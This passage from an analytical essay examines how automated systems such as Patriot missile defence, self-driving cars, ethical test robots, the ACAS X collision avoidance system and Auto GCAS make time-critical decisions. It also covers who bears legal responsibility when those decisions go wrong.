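Suryana and colleagues do not present the overtaking result as a recommendation, and they acknowledge that the framework does not determine which weights are right. They note that a police officer may see crossing the line as simply illegal, whereas their formula gives it partial credit. The framework is probably most useful for regulators, who, they suggest, could use it to examine a car's choices without access to its source code. Related work is moving from formulas to trained models and real people. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test whether vision-language models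 respond to human reasons, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares what drivers do in dangerous simulated overtaking with how much control they feel they have.

### Approving a shot or stopping one

Missile defence is a harder test because crews have little time. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) slides give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and detection takes part of that time.

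Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the American Patriot system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The modes differ most when the crew is distracted, confused or too slow. Such a crew lets an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode, but may let the system destroy a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

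Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft. The Army originally advised against using the automatic mode but grew confident in it after the 1991 Gulf War.

### The Tornado and the Hornet

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery's crew. The computer's criteria covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that the Tornado's descent met them.

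The battery sent the Tornado an electronic challenge, but the aircraft's transponder did not reply because of a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of challenge, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of other traffic. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

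It is unclear how much of a decision the crew made. The Ministry of Defence describes them as launching the missile, but according to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, the shootings were believed to have happened in automatic mode, in which case the crew would only have failed to stop the launch. Either way, the system failed the tracking condition, because the crew's reason for firing was to stop an attack, while the machine was responding to a flight profile that a friendly aircraft could share.

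Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. Eleven days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. A battalion-level officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

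The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary from US Central Command. In this account, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Three observers who each make an independent mistake once in 1,000 cases will all be wrong together once in a billion. But if the same interference fools all of them, they will be wrong together once in 1,000, so three matching reports are no stronger evidence than one.

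### Why the crews were of so little help

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the campaign. The two mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew that trusted the system because it was nearly always right about aircraft would still have hit a friendly one almost every fifth time it fired.

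A human check can improve on these odds only if the person knows something that the machine does not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, a symbol on a screen and an unanswered challenge. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that the operators' training never covered this. Although a crew was present throughout, this is a failure of tracing, because the people at the console did not know about a weakness that others had already found.

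Although people were in charge of the weapon, nobody was punished for the deaths. The ministry's inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, including the classification criteria and the planning of flight routes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew. In the Hornet case, according to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, which Hawley thought unwarranted. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was justified.

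The Air Force responded to the second shooting by requiring its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence, a strict application of the view that a person must decide. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that crews need the automatic mode against a large salvo, and asks for longer training and less trust in the machine. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. Both proposals seem sensible, but neither removes the problem that one Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

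Similar mistakes still happen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to their carrier after mistaking one for an incoming missile. The cruiser shot down one F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an investigation that blamed a rapid series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment.

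### Weapons rules in late 2026

Governments have not agreed on how much human control the law should require. Talks in Geneva under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which required the consent of all 128 parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, more than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United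 States and Russia.

American policy uses a looser standard than meaningful human control. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempts some operator-supervised defensive systems from its special senior review if they protect people against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand. This exception is meant for weapons like a Patriot in automatic mode. Hawley's experience suggests that such wording has limited effect by itself. The military already required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and he found that officials considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

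### Asking the driver to take over

Cars allow even less time. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h reaches the pedestrian 1.1 s after she steps out. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 s to respond to a takeover request or a hazard. In that time, the car would travel about 37 m, more than twice the distance to the pedestrian. Response times also vary widely. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took from about 2 s to almost 26 s to take over when there was no urgency.

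A driver who responds quickly may still respond badly, since the driver also has to work out what is happening. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds of warning. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Hawley, drawing on experience with the Patriot missile system, doubts that people who have stopped paying attention to the road will ever take over quickly and smoothly.

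UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself, and leaves sudden emergencies to the car. A takeover request works for a motorway exit or a failing sensor, which the car can anticipate. When a pedestrian steps out, the car could brake while sounding an alarm, but it would have chosen braking over swerving before the driver looked up.

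### Deciding earlier

Defenders of automation reply that people do decide, but in advance. A legislator can set a maximum acceptable risk, an engineer can set the weights, and a company can decide where its cars operate and how fast. These people have time to think and consult others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows for decisions made in advance, and so does ordinary traffic law, under which officials set speed limits without knowing which pedestrians they will save.

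The counter-reply is that nobody has then decided the particular case. The engineer weighed pedestrians against cyclists in general, without considering that this pedestrian is running from an attacker or that this cyclist has a child on the back. In the Tornado case, for example, people had decided in advance what an anti-radiation missile looks like, and that decision led to the deaths of two airmen whom none of them would have chosen to shoot at.

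But better decisions in advance could have prevented that. The inquiry called for narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq actually had, and someone could have set those before the war. The objection is strongest where waiting is safe. A weapon sent to attack can usually hold its fire until a person has looked, so requiring a person to decide on each target may save a bystander, though the attacker loses an opportunity. A moving car can't wait safely in the same way, because carrying straight on also endangers someone. Banning automated cars would return the choice to a human driver, who would have the same second to decide and would probably react more slowly.

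### Who pays and who is to blame

The law increasingly separates compensation from blame. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that anyone made a bad decision. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

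If a person is supposed to be supervising, a court may divide the responsibility. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot driver assistance killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

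Criminal blame is harder to divide, because it usually requires knowledge, intention or serious carelessness. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There were grounds for blaming her, but the engineers who programmed the one-second pause faced no charges. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

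Once the remaining rules of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force, the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and an authorised company will be responsible for the car's behaviour. The company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. If the company reported everything honestly and its car still chose badly between a pedestrian and a cyclist, the victim could receive compensation even though no one had committed a crime.

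## Whether a machine can know enough before time runs out

The five views require different amounts of information. To brake in its lane, a car only has to detect that something is ahead and too close. To choose between braking and swerving by expected harm, it also has to identify who is in the next lane and estimate where each person will be a second from now, how likely each collision is and how badly it would hurt them. Processing that information takes time, and deciding late can do more harm than deciding with less information.

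### What a tenth of a second costs

In the original example, a car at 50 km/h that responds in 0.3 s hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. If it computes for another 0.1 s before braking, it hits her at about 23 km/h. Each extra 0.1 s adds 2 × 8 × 13.9 × 0.1 = 22 m²/s² to the square of the impact speed, or about 12% of the energy the car had before braking. The extra computing is worthwhile only if it improves the car's choice enough to make up for the harder collision.

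In *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), Li, Wang and Ramanan measured this tradeoff between accuracy and delay for object detection. The usual test compares a detector's output with the image it received, however long the detector took, while theirs compares the latest finished output with where the objects are now. They used 24 videos of city streets at 30 frames per second and scored the detectors by mean average precision.

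| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Accurate detector (700 ms per frame), ignoring delay | 38.0 |
| Same detector, counting delay | 6.2 |
| Fast detector (31 ms) | 6.0 |
| Medium detector (57 ms) | 12.0 |
| Medium detector (93 ms) with scheduling and forecasting | 17.8 |
| Scheduling and forecasting with unlimited processors | 20.3 |

The accurate detector's output was out of date by the time it arrived, since a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 m in the 700 ms the detector needed. The fast detector kept up with the video but worked on heavily shrunken images and missed too much. The best results came from detectors that took longer than the 33 ms between frames, combined with software that projected each object's movement forward to the present. Leaving the processor idle for a moment sometimes helped, because it could then start on a new frame instead of one that was about to go out of date.

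Scores fell most for small objects. The accurate detector scored 17.0 on them when delay didn't count, while the best set-up scored only 4.0 when it did. This matters because distant pedestrians look small, and a car should detect them early.

The result with unlimited processors does not justify Li and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is fundamental, whatever the hardware. More processors let the software work on more frames at once, but each frame still takes as long, so the test does not show what faster chips would achieve. The scores come from a 2017 graphics processor and are weak evidence of how current cars would perform.

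Later detectors predict where objects will be in the next frame. According to *DaDe* (2022), they score better but can fail when processing takes too long, because they always predict exactly one frame ahead. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that processing time for 3D data varies with traffic density and weather, so processing may be slowest on a crowded street in the rain.

Current learned planners vary widely in speed. *GridDriver* (2026) reports 33 ms per plan on a desktop graphics card, while the model in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) takes 1.1 s. General-purpose models are slower still. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them steer a Toyota Corolla round a course of cones at low speed. The models' median times before a motion command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 s, and the car could keep moving in the meantime. In an earlier version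 of the set-up, the car travelled 2.4 m while a model planned a turn. The control software then rejected the valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path.

### When to stop computing

Around 1990, Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell, Eric Wefald and others studied how a machine with limited computing power should divide its time between calculating and acting. The basic rule is to continue computing only while

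expected improvement in the choice > expected cost of the delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm of hitting the pedestrian is 0.05 at 16 km/h and 0.10 at 23 km/h. Computing for another 0.1 s would raise the impact speed from 16 to 23 km/h, but has a chance q of finding a path that hits nobody. The expected harm of continuing is 0.10 × (1 − q), so the car should continue only if q is above 50%. It can't calculate q during an emergency without taking more time, so designers have to estimate it beforehand, for example by testing how often a longer search finds a better trajectory in similar scenes.

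That calculation assumes that the car does nothing while it computes, but it can brake at the same time. An anytime algorithm stores the best answer it has found so far, so the machine can act on it whenever time runs out. Such a planner can start with braking in its lane and replace that answer only if it finds a better one. If the search finds nothing better, the harm stays at 0.05, so even a small chance of success makes the search worthwhile.

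Braking also leaves more time to steer. With the tyre grip assumed earlier, moving 2 m sideways takes about 0.71 s. At 0.3 s after the pedestrian steps out, the car is 10.8 m from her. If it continues at full speed for another 0.1 s, it then has 0.68 s before it reaches her, too little to get round her. If it brakes for that 0.1 s and then releases the brakes to steer, it has 0.72 s. Braking first therefore need not rule out a swerve, although no car could rely on such a thin margin because real brakes and steering take time to respond.

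Software can also adjust its deadline to the situation. In *D3* (2022), Ionel Gog and colleagues describe driving software that gives its components less time when a hazard is close and more time on an open road. If a component misses its deadline, the software switches to a prepared response. Over 50 km of difficult simulated driving, this design reduced collisions by 68% compared with earlier scheduling methods. A designer still has to choose how quickly the deadline shrinks, and therefore when the software should stop searching for a better option.

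### The robot that rescued neither

More computing doesn't help if the options are equally good. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) showed this with small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 m, where a marked square represented a hole. One robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. Another, the rescuer, could steer into the first robot's path and trigger its collision avoidance, which would turn it away from the hole.

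Every half second, the rescuer's software simulated about 30 possible actions, each 10 s into the future. It scored the danger to everyone, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If all the actions were equally safe for the human, the rescuer continued towards its own destination. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for her. With one human in danger, the rescuer succeeded every time.

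The researchers then added a second human, at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs:

| Humans rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the 14 failures, the rescuer had enough time to save one human, but it started towards one, switched to the other, and lost both. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this to the software's ability to change its decision every half second. In one failed run, the rescuer detected both dangers after 5.7 s and had missed its chance by 10.5 s, so it had time for about ten rounds of simulation. Overhead cameras tracked everyone's position, so it wasn't short of information. The successful runs depended on accidental differences in timing that put one human in danger slightly earlier.

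Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have saved one human in most of the failed runs. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any such rule because they thought it should be based on ethics, not engineering. Their view of who should decide is reasonable, but leaving the choice open was the worst option for the two humans.

Later versions considered fewer actions and switched between them less readily. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) contrasts the original design, which evaluated every point on a grid, with a successor that samples a few options. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe that successor, a humanoid robot, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. It compares at most five options about once a second and imposes the best one only if its score beats the next best by at least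 0.2. This prevents small measurement errors from changing the robot's course. Taken literally, though, the rule would impose neither of two rescues with equal scores, so a robot that had not yet started towards anyone might continue on its original course.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the single score with ranked rules and used thresholds to ignore unimportant differences. They also proved properties of the decision software by checking every combination of inputs it could receive. However, their ranking assumes that no two options have the same value on any measure. Both later robots faced only one endangered human, so neither experiment shows whether the changes would have solved the original problem.

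A car that replans ten times a second could switch back and forth in the same way. In one version of the pedestrian and cyclist example, the Munich planner assigned a cost of 0.0901 to braking and 0.0889 to swerving, and a slightly different measurement in the next frame could reverse their order. A car that steers halfway into the next lane and back may endanger both people.

### Where people will be

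Predictions of where a pedestrian will go largely extend her recent movement, so they go wrong when she changes it. If she is crossing at 1.4 m/s and suddenly stops, a prediction that she will keep walking is off by 1.4 m after one second and 4.2 m after three. A car is less than 2 m wide, so an error of this size can determine whether the car hits her.

Christoph Keller and Dariu Gavrila compared four prediction methods in *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* (2014). The methods performed about equally well while pedestrians kept walking. Around the moment a pedestrian stopped at the kerb, the two more advanced methods were 10 to 50 cm more accurate when predicting up to 0.77 s ahead. These two also used the motion of the pedestrian's body in the image, which can reveal a change before her position does.

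*Social GAN* (Agrim Gupta and colleagues, 2018), a well-known network for predicting movement in crowds, was off by about 0.8 m on average after 3.2 s. Newer networks have cut errors on the same recordings by more than half. But these figures count only the closest of 20 guesses, and a car has to act before it knows which guess is right.

### How badly they would be hurt

The Munich planner estimates injury from speed, mass, angle and point of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues call predicting harm a research field of its own and do not report how accurate their formula is. Their simulations suggest the estimates are rough. The calculated risk to people outside the car was clearly lower with this planner than with a selfish one, but the total harm to them in simulated crashes was similar. The researchers attribute the mismatch to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number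 of crashes.

Studies of real crashes agree that impact speed strongly affects a pedestrian's risk of death but disagree about the size of the effect. Brian Tefft's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2013), which uses American data, puts the average risk of death at 25% for an impact at 51 km/h. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander's *Pedestrian Fatality Risk as a Function of Car Impact Speed* (2009), which uses German data, puts it at about 8% at 50 km/h. The studies cover different vehicles and periods, so both estimates may be accurate for the crashes studied, but a designer has to choose a risk curve for the cars and people on the road today.

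Age explains some of the variation in risk that speed does not. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph (40 km/h) faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph (56 km/h). The Munich planner does not use age, for moral reasons. That may well be right, but it limits the accuracy of the planner's estimates, even with perfect sensors.

### How an error of 12 cm reverses the choice

In the later version of the pedestrian and cyclist example, braking had a total risk of 0.09. Swerving had a total risk of 0.07, made up of a 15% chance of hitting the cyclist at a harm of 0.4, plus a risk of 0.01 to the passenger. Suppose the 15% comes from a prediction that the car will miss her by 0.5 m, with a bell-shaped error around that figure. The car hits her if she turns out to be more than 0.5 m closer than predicted, and the probability of that is

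p = P(Z > 0.5 / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in metres and Z is a standard bell-shaped variable. The chance of a collision then depends on how uncertain the prediction is:

| σ | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Total risk of swerving | Lower total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 5% | 0.029 | Swerving |
| 0.48 m | 15% | 0.070 | Swerving |
| 0.60 m | 20% | 0.091 | Braking |
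| 0.70 m | 24% | 0.105 | Braking |

If the planner assumes a σ of 0.48 m and the true figure is 0.60 m, it swerves when it should have braked. An error in the harm estimate can have a similar effect. If the true harm from the slow collision with the pedestrian is 0.075 instead of 0.1, the risk of braking falls to 0.068 and braking becomes the better choice. Errors that affect one person more than another, such as ignoring that the pedestrian is 30 and the cyclist 70, can change the ranking, but a curve that overstates everyone's injuries by the same factor would not change it here.

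Defenders of harm weighing can reasonably reply that small errors reverse the ranking only when the options are nearly equal, so the wrong choice adds little to total harm. With a σ of 0.60 m, swerving is worse than braking by only 0.001. This is less reassuring to the cyclist than to someone who cares only about total harm, because the error determines whether the car endangers her or the pedestrian.

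### Rules that are hard to compute

Even with perfect information, a machine could not apply every rule in time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) analyzes moral decisions using complexity theory, which studies how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Two older results are relevant to driving. In 1987, John Canny and John Reif proved that finding a path for a single point with limited speed among moving obstacles is NP-hard, even if every obstacle moves in a straight line at constant speed. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the same year, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that choosing the best series of actions with incomplete information belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still.

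The number of possible outcomes grows quickly because people's movements combine. If each of ten people nearby might do one of three things, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If each of them can choose among three options twice more, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion.

Some moral rules avoid most of this work. Expected total harm is the sum of each person's expected harm, so a planner needs only 10 × 3 = 30 checks for each trajectory, provided it already has a probability for each movement. Comparing every pair of people, as the equality term does, adds 45 comparisons. A rule that minimised the chance of hurting more than one person would be harder to compute, because it depends on people's combined movements. If people react to the car and to one another, every rule that relies on predictions has this difficulty, because the probabilities also depend on those combinations.

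Proofs of this kind concern the worst case. In practice, planners consider a limited set of trajectories over a few seconds and accept a good one without proving that it is the best. Certainty is possible only in much simpler settings. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the problem of the two endangered humans on a grid of 25 squares so that software could check every possible course of events. They proved that the robot would save a human whenever it detected the danger and had a safe path to her. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the human.

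### Which views this helps

This evidence favours braking as a first response. Braking requires little information and no search, and the car can keep searching for a better option while it slows down. The evidence gives less support to a rule against ever swerving, because the car may have been tracking an empty lane for several seconds before the pedestrian appeared. The legal exceptions that permit a safe swerve also require the car to estimate risks, so a rule-following car can't avoid prediction altogether.

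The case for having machines weigh harm is weakest in the last second, especially if the options are close in expected harm and endanger different people. Weighing harm is more useful earlier. Predictions three seconds ahead are less accurate than predictions one second ahead, but the car can respond to a possible danger by slowing down, which usually helps whoever turns out to be there. The evidence counts more strongly against policies based on public preferences about whom to save, because they may require the car to identify and count people as well as predict their movements.

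Training does much of the computing before anyone is in danger, which supports the view that machines should learn how to act. A trained network can choose a trajectory in tens of milliseconds without comparing every option, though its speed doesn't make the choice right. It also can't detect a cyclist behind a van any better than other software with the same sensors.

People can't do the missing calculation in the last second either, but they can decide beforehand what the machine should do when its estimates are too uncertain to show which of two options is better. For example, it could brake in its lane or continue the manoeuvre it has already begun.

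## Machines that already act on weights fixed in advance

For decades, engineers and doctors have made ethically weighted decisions in advance. Airliners carry equipment that directs pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft, some fighter jets pull themselves out of a dive, and implanted defibrillators shock a heart that has a dangerous rhythm. In each case, people have already decided how bad a needless action is compared with a missed emergency, so the machine only has to look up an answer or apply a quick test.

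### Instructions from a table

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works from fixed rules. It projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it simulates a climb and a descent, assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, and picks the direction that leaves more space. That assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

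The designers of its successor, ACAS X, replaced the rules with costs. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain, a near-collision has a very large cost and an alert has a small one. Strengthening or reversing an instruction costs extra. The designers also supply probabilities for how the aircraft will move and how quickly the pilots will respond. A computer then starts from the moment of a possible collision, where it knows the costs, and works backwards one step at a time:

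V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

In this equation, s is a situation, a is an action, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of that action, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. V(s) is the lowest expected cost from s onward. The computer works out V(s′) before V(s), so it never has to list every possible series of movements. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, five variables were enough to describe a situation. In 2012 the calculation covered up to 10 million situations, took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the equipment estimates its situation once a second and looks up the cost of each action.

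The equipment can also choose to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 for a near-collision, 1 for an alert and 5 for a reversal, and that two aircraft are approaching at almost the same height. An alert now has a 20% chance of needing a reversal and leaves a 0.1% chance of a near-collision, so its expected penalty is 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 3. If the equipment waits a few seconds, there is a 60% chance that the aircraft drift apart without an alert. Otherwise it issues a late alert, which leaves a 0.3% chance of a near-collision. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.4 × (1 + 0.003 × 1,000) = 1.6, which is lower, so the equipment waits.

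If the penalty for a near-collision is 10,000 instead, the figures become 12 for alerting and 12.4 for waiting, so the equipment alerts at once. In both versions, the risk of a near-collision is 0.12% with waiting and 0.10% with alerting. The penalty is an ethical weight because it determines how much extra danger designers accept to spare pilots a needless alert. A simplified version of the ACAS X table included this kind of delayed alert, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS.

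### Finding the right costs

Nobody could derive the weights from a principle. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustment over 15 months, in which experts examined simulated encounters and changed the weights when they disliked the result. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describe an automated search for good settings that analysts occasionally interrupt to add their preferences.

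The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the danger. Winfield's robot behaved similarly, switching between two people and often rescuing neither. The designers increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. Reversals then fell to about a third of the TCAS figure.

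ACAS X also requires the aircraft with the higher identification number to reverse direction if the equipment on two aircraft chooses the same direction at the same moment. The number has no moral significance, but any agreed way of breaking the tie is better than risking a collision.

Some weights reflect what pilots will accept. Climbing towards an aircraft above is occasionally the safest course, but pilots are reluctant to do it, so the designers limited such instructions to cases that clearly need them. Crews normally carry out the instructions themselves, and Wagner (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that they are trained to obey immediately. But The Air Current reports FAA figures showing 65% compliance with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. If one set of instructions prevents 95% of collisions when pilots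 obey, and 70% of them do, it prevents about 66% overall. Another set that prevents only 90% when pilots obey, but that 80% of them follow, prevents 72%.

### Safer than the older system, in simulation

The published comparisons with TCAS all favour ACAS X, though by different amounts.

| Study | Improvement in safety | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 47% | 40% |
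| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% | 59% in the summary, 50% in the main text |
| EUROCONTROL, 2022 | 16 to 24% if pilots obey, about 47% if one does not | about 60% |

The last row comes from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which tested a later version on simulated encounters modelled on European radar records. It is probably the best guide to what European passengers would gain. The benefit is larger when one pilot disobeys, as one would hope from a system whose designers allowed for varied pilot behaviour.

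Holland and colleagues also separate near-collisions that the equipment fails to prevent from those its instructions cause. For every 1,000 that would happen without a system, TCAS fails to prevent about 19 and causes 16, while ACAS X fails to prevent about 7 and causes 8. Analysts usually give more attention to the near-collisions the system causes. This emphasis resembles the view that a car should not swerve into a cyclist who was safe. Analysts still accept a system that causes some near-collisions because it prevents far more.

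EUROCONTROL found TCAS slightly more effective than ACAS X when both aircraft have collision avoidance and are between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. Airliner passengers who lose a little safety in this band also fly through the others, where ACAS X does better. But a pedestrian who loses safety to protect motorists may never gain safety elsewhere in return.

The optimised table also depends on which situations its designers modelled. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed this to leaving such approaches out of the model. The designers later made a separate table for them.

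### A limit that outlived its reason

ACAS X does not yet have a record in airline service. The FAA approved a standard for the airliner version in 2020, and European law has allowed it as an alternative to the latest TCAS since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that no operator had deployed it in Europe by June 2026. A product manager at the manufacturer ACSS told the magazine that airliners would probably not have it until 2035 to 2040, because American rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types.

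Congress may speed up the adoption of ACAS X. Noëth (2026), in *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*, reports that lawmakers agreed in principle in November to require receivers for the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X needs these receivers, but an airline that fits them does not have to install ACAS X.

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, warned of traffic about 20 seconds beforehand but gave no instruction to climb. Its designers had switched off such instructions for descending aircraft below 900 feet to limit needless alerts. As The Air Current explains, transponders in the 1970s and 1980s could not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one waiting on the ground. Later transponders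 could, but nobody changed the limit. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, has the same limit so that it stays consistent with TCAS and with what crews already know.

The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS X giving instructions down to 300 feet. According to Wagner, who led the investigation's work on the airliner's systems, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. Lowering the limit for every aircraft could create other dangers, since a pilot who is about to land has little height or speed to spare. Still, the old balance between missed dangers and needless alerts rested on a technical limitation that had disappeared, which shows why somebody needs to check, years later, whether the reasons for a decision made in advance still hold.

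### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than ACAS X by flying the aircraft itself. It protects fighter pilots who are about to hit the ground, for example because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

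The software predicts where the aircraft is heading and compares this with stored terrain data. According to Air Combat Command, it first prompts the pilot to act. If he does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then hands control back. Its designers ranked its requirements:

1. Do no harm, for example by putting the aircraft out of control.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
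3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply deliberately. If the software took over whenever this looked dangerous, it could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and pilots would want to switch it off.

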